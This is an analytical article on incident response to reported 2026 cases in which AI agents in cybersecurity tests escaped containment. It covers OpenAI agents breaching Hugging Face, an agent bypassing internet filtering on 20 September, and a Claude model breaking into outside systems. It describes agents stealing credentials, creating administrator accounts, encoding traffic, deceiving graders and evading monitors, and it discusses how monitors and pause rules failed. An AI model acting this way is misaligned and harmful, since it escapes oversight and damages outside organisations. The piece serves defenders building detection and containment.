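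There may have been other warnings. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, a Reuters report from July, cites three unnamed people who said an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. One of them said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters couldn't establish whether either the notes or the disconnection was linked to the July attack. OpenAI said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't say what they were.

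### The alert of 19 July

By 19 July the agents had left Hugging Face and were attacking OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's security tool detected unusual calls involving accounts and permissions, and raised an alert at 12:03. Responders began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes later.

At 14:43, while the alert was open, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from OpenAI's store. These included credentials for the security tool's sensors. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. An agent solved its assigned challenge at 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the tests.

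The report doesn't include the time a person first looked at the alert. If nobody read it for five hours, OpenAI needed better paging. If someone spent those hours investigating, the alert probably lacked context. If someone was waiting for permission to stop the tests, the on-call staff needed more authority.

OpenAI's summary dates the first containment measures to 20 July, although its detailed timeline shows staff stopping tests on the afternoon of the 19th. Much of the work happened on the 20th, when responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July staff had reported all work with the family of models involved shut down, but they found another copy still running and shut it down on 29 July.

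OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face intrusion almost by accident. While investigating its own alert, it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the intrusion and had found the name of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation.

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The companies might have made the connection earlier if OpenAI had also sent a list of its servers and asked whether any appeared in Hugging Face's logs. If Hugging Face had found the server's name by then, OpenAI would have had two days to stop the agents before they read the 956 secrets.

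### Hugging Face's weekend

Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, and ran their first command there at 16:07. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used language models to separate real signals from daily noise in its security telemetry. Links between several signals then revealed the intrusion. Eilertsen and colleagues had tested similar triage only on an invented alert.

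Hugging Face doesn't say in this disclosure when the first alert fired or when a person responded. The company published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary of that account by the consultancy noze, doesn't give either time.

Judging by the published dates, staff probably recognised the intrusion between 43 and 58 hours after the first data left. In its disclosure of Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. According to noze, the agents' last action came at 14:14 that day, after the security team had cut network access. Automatic signals may well have fired already on the Saturday.

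Accounts differ on why it took so long. noze writes that several security tools produced signals, but that no person or system raised their severity enough, and that correlation was missing. This seems to contradict Hugging Face's statement that correlation exposed the attack. knightmare (2026), in the Chinese-language blog post *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？*, gives an account that fits both, in which the tools linked some of the signals but the result didn't reach the engineers on call.

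The system most likely recognised parts of the attack over the weekend but didn't rate them highly enough to wake anyone. Hugging Face's remedy also supports this explanation, since the company changed its alerting so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week".

Paging an engineer earlier could have made a large difference. noze reports that the agents gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of connected machines) at 22:43 on Saturday, 6 hours and 36 minutes after their first command. If an alert had reached an engineer two hours after that command, she would still have had more than four hours to shut them out. The agents at Hugging Face took much longer to do their worst damage than the billing agent, whose session lasted six minutes.

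### Reading 17,613 actions

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of the attack, covers 17,613 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, almost 108 hours. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company on how it assembled this record. Investigators recovered the agents' logs from another firm's code sandbox, which the agents had used as a base. They matched the entries to commands and compared them with Hugging Face's own logs. The recovered logs were particularly useful for 9 and 10 July, before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. Those two days account for 4,914 actions, or 28% of the total.

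Some evidence also comes from outside OpenAI and Hugging Face. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence provider describes 544 objects that its service catalogued from two public repositories the agents used for storage. The upload times run from 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July, and the record covers less than a tenth of the attack.

At one minute per action, a person would need 294 hours to review all 17,613 actions. At one minute per group, the review would still take about 105 hours. Hugging Face instead gave the log to language-model agents, which reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours rather than days. It doesn't say how often the models made mistakes or how staff checked the results.

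The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs missed evidence. According to noze, it found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after they reproduced the encoding key. If the investigators had relied on the first search to decide which passwords and keys to replace, most of the exposed ones could have stayed in use.

Hugging Face first tried to do this work with leading models through commercial services. Investigators had to send the models real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Zhang and colleagues' model-based reviewers met similar refusals.

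Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs didn't have to leave the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. A company could test one with a log from an exercise in which its own staff play the attackers, since a harmless sample might not trigger a refusal.

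The episode soon became part of a wider argument about open models. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), Nvidia cited it as evidence that defenders need models they can run and adapt themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open access might sometimes help attackers more than defenders. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. A security team can follow Hugging Face's advice without taking a side on what AI developers should release.

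### Where the response broke down

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First agent message, 12 May | OpenAI team notices the message board, about 26 May | About 14 days |
| That observation | Port-sweep alert, 27 June | About 32 days |
| Port-sweep alert | OpenAI takes the package server offline, 5 July | 8 days |
| Port-sweep alert | First data leaves Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | About 2 weeks |
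| Cyber tests resume, 7 July | First data leaves Hugging Face | About 4 days |
| First data leaves Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts network access, by 13 July, 14:14 | At most 57 hours 36 minutes |
| First data leaves Hugging Face | OpenAI's next alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's alert of 19 July | OpenAI begins stopping the tests, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First data leaves Hugging Face | OpenAI recognises its agents' role, 20 July | About 9 days |

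Hugging Face's dwell time of two and a half days was shorter than the 14-day median that Mandiant reported for 2025, but the agents still had time to copy private data and source code.

Logging worked better than the rest of the response, and both companies could later reconstruct events to the minute. The main weakness in OpenAI's logging was in attributing actions to individual agents. Many tests used the same credential for the package server, so the server's log would often have shown the same account for different agents. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new tests on 5 and 6 July.

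OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but OpenAI reports none between 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, and 19 July. The whole attack on Hugging Face took place in those eleven and a half days. OpenAI already used language models to monitor some agents' written reasoning, mainly that of agents its staff used for coding. It did less of this monitoring on agents whose safety filters it had switched off for hacking tests, although those agents were probably more dangerous.

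OpenAI could also have watched some tasks more closely than others. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI later found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700 (93/198 divided by 7/700). Agents that worked longer were also more likely to use the board. A reviewer would do well to start with sessions that run for hours on tasks that may be impossible.

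The failures of interpretation are harder to excuse. On 27 June the responders had identified the source, the message board and the route into the network, so more data might not have changed their advice. They seem to have asked only whether the activity came from an approved test, but they also needed to ask whether the test required it. OpenAI could register the machines each test is meant to attack, as the billing company registers its bulk mailings, and send an alert on any attempt to reach any other machine.

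They could also have compared the cost of pausing with the cost of wrongly letting the agents continue. Suppose pausing a test for a day costs $20,000, and letting agents continue outside the test's limits would cause $10 million in damage. If a pause would prevent that damage, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the agents are outside the limits exceeds 0.2%. The real costs are unknown, but the damage from pausing a test is usually small and easy to reverse.

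The decision to resume on 7 July rested on better evidence than the one on 27 June, since responders had by then found and fixed serious flaws. But they also had proof that agents had taken over a server. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI suffered an ordinary failure of security operations because it didn't assume that its isolated test environment would eventually fail. He is right about the principle, and by 7 July OpenAI knew a breach had occurred because it had just finished cleaning it up.

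Escalation failed at both companies. At OpenAI, the people who made the 7 July decision apparently either weren't told about the late-May observation and the on-call staff's findings of 27 June, or weren't told why they mattered. At Hugging Face, the signals apparently didn't reach the engineers on call. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. Weekend staffing could explain the delay at Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI's responders let the test go on after investigating on a Saturday.

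### Would OpenAI's present monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended its model-based monitoring to more tests and training runs. The monitor reads agents' available reasoning and tool calls for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI says this system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face if it had been running.

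The timing is plausible because the agents were back on the internet 76.5 hours before the first data left Hugging Face. The monitor could have missed the first two days and still given a day's warning. It would also have had many chances to flag the activity. If it had only a 5% chance of flagging each of 60 sessions, and its errors were independent, it would have had about a 95% chance of flagging at least one (1 − 0.95^60). OpenAI adds that the models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the test's automatic graders, which would have made their behaviour easier to spot.

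But OpenAI made this claim about its own product, and it says hindsight made it better at finding this kind of behaviour in old sessions. The report doesn't identify the activity that would have triggered the page or estimate how many harmless sessions the same monitor would flag. Suppose the monitor read 100,000 sessions a day and wrongly paged staff for one in 10,000. The warning about Hugging Face would then have been one of about eleven pages that day, and it would have helped only if someone took it seriously.

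Staff might not have acted on a correct page. They let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, which gave OpenAI about two weeks' notice. OpenAI now says the monitor would have given it one day. It has since told responders to pause an activity if they can't quickly establish that an alert is false. Under that rule, a day would probably have been enough, since on 19 July the company stopped the tests less than six hours after an alert.

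OpenAI makes a similar claim for auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. That is encouraging, but it would be useful to know how many ordinary ExploitGym actions it also flagged. OpenAI says its filter for dangerous cybersecurity work would also have marked the agents' ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But such a filter would flag even agents that did only the assigned hacking, so it wouldn't show which ones had gone outside the test.

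OpenAI could test the claim by fixing the monitor's settings and running it on all sessions from May to July and from several ordinary weeks. It would publish how many times per day the monitor paged staff. Reviewers would decide which sessions to stop without knowing which belonged to the incident. The test would be more convincing if it included attacks that the monitor's designers hadn't known about.

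### What outsiders found first

In some cases, outsiders have found activity by OpenAI's agents that the company had missed or hadn't disclosed. A company may learn of an incident long before it tells the public, and the two dates need separate explanations.

| Activity | When the company knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages inside OpenAI from May | A team noticed by about 26 May | OpenAI described it at Black Hat in early August |
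| Intrusion at Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face: probably 13 July | 16 July |
| OpenAI's agents as the source of that intrusion | OpenAI: 20 July | 21 July |
| Agents probe Hugging Face through users' accounts from 13 May | OpenAI: at least partly by August | Partly in August, with more in September |
| Agents attack the RubyGems software repository | OpenAI: after an outside group found it, according to unnamed sources | Outsiders reported it before OpenAI acknowledged it |

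Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, uncovered the probing in May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before major hack* reports that in September he found evidence that agents had taken over two user accounts and sent unusual files to Hugging Face's servers. He and other researchers saw no evidence of a breach. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers said the activity went beyond what its August report had described.

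Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July intrusion if it had noticed the probing in May. This is possible, especially if Hugging Face had complained. But OpenAI had stronger evidence on 27 June and 5 July and continued the tests both times, so a warning in May might not have changed the outcome.

The incident at RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby language, is a clearer case of late discovery. According to two unnamed people cited by The Straits Times, OpenAI's staff realised that its agents were responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found the activity. OpenAI acknowledged other incidents only after outsiders reported them, but that doesn't establish when it first knew about them.

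A company whose agents can reach the internet should treat complaints from outside as a source of alerts. It needs a public address for reports, someone who reads them at weekends, and logs that staff can search by destination and time. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind it. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed would help victims work out whom to contact. The company would have to attach them at a point the agents don't control, since an agent that had left its test environment might remove them.

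## From alert to stopping the agent, since August 2026

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the agents more than five and a half hours after an alert. In its August report, OpenAI published rules meant to shorten that time. The rules cover alerts from the language models that monitor its agents' reasoning and tool calls.

When a monitor finds worrying activity, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment themselves. If they can't prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

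The August rule changes what happens when people are unsure. Had it applied on 27 June, the responders would have had to show that nothing was wrong to let the test continue.

The rule still depends on people, and several parts of the plan were unfinished in August. OpenAI was working on software to end an evaluation if nobody answered a page. Until that software works, an agent can keep running while a page goes unanswered. OpenAI was also working on tools to find and halt every session of a given type across the company, and was still deciding how severe each kind of behaviour was and who could pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart.

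In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a human, who reviews the session after it has stopped. Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to run monitors that end the exercise when a model goes out of bounds.

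Anthropic's post gives no deadline for a human response. A deadline matters less where software has already stopped the agent, but Anthropic monitors most of its other internal agents after the fact. In a later assessment, Anthropic tested live and after-the-fact monitors on its own incidents. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but the after-the-fact monitors missed the most serious incident because they accepted the claim in the model's written reasoning that the real internet was a simulation. Anthropic already knew about most of these incidents when it built the live monitors, so the test is weaker evidence that they would catch new ones.

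### How many actions an agent can take first

An alert can prevent harm only if the agent stops before doing it. The number of actions the agent takes in the meantime is:

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

Here r is the agent's rate of action, t₁ is the time from the first harmful action to the alert, t₂ is the time until someone decides to stop the agent, and t₃ is the time until it stops.

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack covers 17,613 actions over 107.8 hours, or about 163 an hour. The table applies that average, the rate on the busiest day, and the hypothetical billing agent's rate to four response times. The 65-minute response allows 30 minutes to notify staff, 30 to decide and an assumed 5 to stop the agent. It excludes the time the monitor takes to detect unusual activity.

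| Total response time | July attack, average (163 an hour) | July attack, 11 July (320 an hour) | Billing agent (35 a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds (software) | Less than 1 | About 1 | 6 |
| 4 minutes (a quick engineer) | 11 | 21 | 141 |
| 65 minutes (OpenAI's two goals, just met) | 177 | 347 | All 212 |
| 5 hours 34 minutes (as on 19 July) | 910 | 1,781 | All 212 |

The July average is too low for planning. If the rate varies, r has to be the average rate between the first harmful action and the stop. Alerts are more likely at busy times, because more actions could trigger them. The agents averaged about 108 actions an hour on 9 and 10 July, 320 on 11 July and 131 after that. If every action had the same chance of triggering an alert, the average rate around an alert would be about 207 an hour, 27% above the plain average.

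Even the figure of 207 averages out shorter bursts. Suppose 120 of an hour's 163 actions happened within ten minutes. If an alert went off at the start of that burst and staff took ten minutes to respond, the agents would complete 120 actions in that time, not the 27 predicted from the hourly average.

The number of actions is also only a rough guide to harm. The billing agent's 212th call, which e-mailed the file, did more damage than the 211 look-ups before it. A four-minute response would have let the agent read about 2,700 records but would have stopped the e-mail, which left after almost six minutes. If the agent had e-mailed each batch of records as it read them, the first message would have gone out within about four seconds. The 50-record rule takes five seconds to fire, so even an instant response would have been too late to stop that message.

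Slow detection can make the other two terms almost irrelevant. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest incident the company had disclosed by then went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. According to Anthropic, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a live alert had fired early in the run, responding within an hour would have prevented most of that work.

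### Which actions can wait for an alert

A company can use this calculation to decide which actions need a person's approval. For each tool, it compares the response time it can achieve with the time before harm becomes permanent, and estimates how much harm the agent could do in between.

| Treatment | When it is suitable | Examples for the billing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Review afterwards | Each action does little harm, and staff can undo it | Reading the record of the customer who wrote; drafting a reply; adding a note to a ticket |
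| Pause automatically on an alert | Harm builds up over many actions, or staff have some time to undo it | Reading many customers' records; issuing small refunds that take a day to reach the bank |
| Approve or block beforehand | One action can do serious harm that nobody can undo | Sending customer data to a new domain; deleting backups; giving an account more permissions |

Extra permissions and access to passwords and keys are easy to revoke, but they belong in the last row because of what the agent could do with them in the meantime.

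A company can move some actions out of the last row by making them reversible. If the mail service holds every message to a new domain for ten minutes, the company has that long to act on an alert and cancel the message. If the database keeps deleted records for 30 days in a place the agent can't reach, the company can restore them after a mistaken deletion. These delays are a much smaller burden than having a person approve each action.

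OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with stored copies of web pages instead of live internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The company considers this the responsible choice given the current state of monitoring and alignment research. Some of its earlier training runs had limited access to the live web.

### The cost of stopping harmless agents

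If an automatic rule wrongly stops 1% of the billing agent's sessions, ten customers a day will wait longer for a reply, and staff will have to check ten sessions. The company can probably accept that. Stopping a large training run because of one false alert could waste far more.

Responders can clear many false pages in time to avoid a pause, which lowers the cost of the default-pause rule. Suppose a company gets 100 pages a month, of which 2 are real, and responders clear 90 of the 98 false ones within 30 minutes. They then pause the other ten activities, and 20% of those pauses are justified, although only 2% of the pages were real. If each pause costs $20,000, the ten cost $200,000, which is worthwhile if stopping a real incident saves more than $100,000 on average.

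This assumes that responders never clear a real alert by mistake. A deadline may make such mistakes more likely, especially if pausing the agent annoys colleagues. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated flags on flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. For severe alerts, a company could also require a written reason and a second person's agreement to dismiss one.

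Broad stops disrupt work even when they are justified. In an August post about its research environments, OpenAI says that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the Hugging Face incident, it paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It is usually better to stop one session first and widen the stop if there are signs of a wider problem. There were such signs in July, when the agents were sharing credentials and instructions. Stopping one of them would have left the others running.

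Stopping an agent can also do damage. If the billing agent has cancelled a customer's old payment plan but not yet created the new one, ending the session leaves the customer with no plan. The harness should either let a short, safe operation finish or reverse it. Attackers may also learn to cause stops. If a certain phrase in a ticket always suspends the agent, someone could shut down customer service by sending a thousand tickets containing it, so a person should investigate repeated stops with the same cause.

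### Containment in order

A company has to decide in advance who may take each step, because nobody should be looking for an authorised manager while an agent is running. The billing company could arrange it like this:

| Step | Who may decide | How to check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suspend the session | Software, or the engineer on duty | The logs show no further tool calls |
| 2. Revoke its credentials | Software or the engineer on duty; for a shared credential, the system's owner if available within five minutes | A test request with the old credential fails |
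| 3. Block its network access | The engineer on duty for one machine; the head of security for a whole service | A test connection from that machine fails |
| 4. Preserve the logs | The engineer on duty | A second copy exists under another account |
| 5. Look for related sessions | The person leading the investigation | The search covers every system the credential could open |
| 6. Notify those affected | The head of security, with legal advice | Each recipient confirms that the message arrived |

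Software can carry out the first three steps within seconds of each other. Suspension comes first because a running agent may react to a refused request by looking for another route. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task and often turned to forbidden methods as they kept working. Suspension must also cover any agents the session has started and any jobs it has scheduled. Freezing the session is better than deleting it because its memory and files may show what happened.

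Revoking one credential won't stop an agent that has copied others or holds a key that can create new ones. In July, OpenAI's agents had obtained such a key, so deleting their administrator accounts would not have kept them out for long. Hugging Face revoked the credentials it knew the intruder had reached, then began replacing other secrets as a precaution. Replacing the other secrets takes longer, but a company rarely knows right away everything an agent has read.

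Investigators should copy the evidence before anyone rebuilds a machine. When OpenAI took its damaged package server offline on 5 July, it kept the server's storage, according to its report. At the billing company, the central log store should already hold most records, but it won't have temporary files from the agent's machine.

The search for related sessions can cover far more than the original incident. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts of tests that had internet access. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) for Claude to read. The search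 found no other cases as serious. The simple scan was a good place to start because it didn't depend on anyone knowing which tests were misconfigured.

A company can be slow to report an incident even after it knows what happened. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal on 18 June. OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 30 days later. An early message needs only the times, the systems and accounts involved, and a contact. The recipient can then revoke credentials and save its logs while the sender continues to investigate.

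An agent should also have a working way to stop itself. Anthropic says that in the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort its task, then broke into outside systems. A "stop and report" tool takes almost no effort to add, though it doesn't help when the agent fails to recognize a problem.

### Restarting safely

An agent that restarts with the same instructions, permissions and saved notes may do the same thing again. Before the billing agent restarts, staff should find the cause, fix it, issue new credentials and remove any notes saved during the harmful session. They can then use a test copy of the system to replay the ticket that caused the trouble. If the agent handles it correctly, it can start with a small share of the tickets, tighter limits and a person reading every session. Someone outside the team that needs the agent's work should approve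 the restart.

After July, OpenAI cleared each kind of work separately and set conditions on the work's network access, instructions and monitoring. It didn't automatically clear even lower-risk cybersecurity tests. Anthropic resumed most of its training but kept some high-risk environments paused until staff could review them.

The user may be able to decide on smaller stops. IT Brief New Zealand reports that a monitor at OpenAI can pause a long session, and the user then reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. The user knows the task best but also wants it finished, which could bias the decision. That risk is acceptable for a questionable file edit, but the security team should review any attempt to use someone else's credential.

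### The incident of 20 September

OpenAI's new arrangements were tested within a month. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet, but it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot, according to a Press Trust of India report in Business Standard, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). After getting an answer to a test question, the agent sent 18 more.

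OpenAI's monitoring system detected this. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the first two times, and Business Standard gives the third.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From outside contact to alert | Up to 15 minutes |
| From alert to a person's acknowledgement | 3 minutes |
| From acknowledgement to manual stop | About 2 hours 30 minutes |

Detection and the first human response were both quick. Of the total of about 2 hours 48 minutes, nearly 90% passed after someone had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. If the alert was severe enough to page someone, the August rule called for a pause within about 30 minutes unless responders could show the alert was false. Under that rule, the run would have ended about 45 minutes after the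 first outside contact.

The confusion suggests a weakness in combining automatic and human stops. A reviewer who sees a run continuing may assume it passed the automatic checks. The alert should therefore show whether the automatic stop has worked. If it hasn't, the person on duty should stop the run without further discussion.

The harm seems to have been small. The agent never identified the blogger, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), and OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. But staff could have been just as slow with an agent copying private data.

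Mediafax reports that a later review found other agents that had also reached outside services, and that OpenAI's monitors had rated some of these cases as less severe than expected. In some cases, the monitors treated an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that it hadn't reached the outside, although its requests had left the test environment. A rule for such alerts should depend on whether a request got out, regardless of what the agent gained from it.

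OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. It decided not to resume training the model from the stopped run. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it had teams of agents try to escape its research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The other training resumed on 1 October.

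OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out that they could have done so with more effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this. Such a weakness matters more than a slow response, because response deadlines only start once a monitor flags something.

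### Drills from planted event to stopped agent

A drill that ends when someone acknowledges the alert would miss the failure OpenAI had on 20 September, which came after the acknowledgement. To find that failure, a drill has to continue until the agent has stopped.

At the billing company, an engineer could plant a test session that opens fake customer records and tries to e-mail them to a domain the company owns. The session's credential should work only on the fake data. One person supervises the drill and can end it at any time, but the staff on duty don't know about it. The results might look like this:

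| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Test session opens its first fake record | 03:10:00 |
| Rule fires | 03:10:05 |
| Page reaches the engineer's phone | 03:10:09 |
| Engineer acknowledges it | 03:12:40 |
| Engineer presses "Suspend" | 03:14:10 |
| Agent makes its last tool call | 03:14:16 |
| Old credential fails a test | 03:14:50 |

The agent ran for 4 minutes 16 seconds, long enough for about 150 calls at the unusual session's rate. Nearly all of that time passed between the alert and the decision to suspend. A faster detection rule could save at most five seconds, so the company would gain much more from letting software suspend the session before a person decides. The time of the last tool call has to come from the log, because pressing a button doesn't prove that the agent stopped.

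In later drills, something should go wrong. The supervisor can turn off the automatic stop, have the first engineer ignore the page, or run the test on a Sunday. Some drills should use a harmless session that looks suspicious, such as a large mailing that finance has registered, to see whether staff can clear it in time. Others should continue through the remaining steps, with a second planted session for the investigators to find and a practice notification to send.

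The company should look at its slowest responses as well as its typical ones. If nine drills take 4 minutes and the tenth takes an hour, the median is still 4 minutes, but a real incident could take as long as the tenth drill. Even after 20 drills without a missed deadline, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence).

Developers have published tests of parts of this process. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new controls caught far more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Anthropic asks its outside testers to have a model try to escape the test environment before an evaluation begins, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. These tests can show whether barriers hold and monitors detect the activity,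 but they don't measure how long an engineer woken at night would take to stop the agent.
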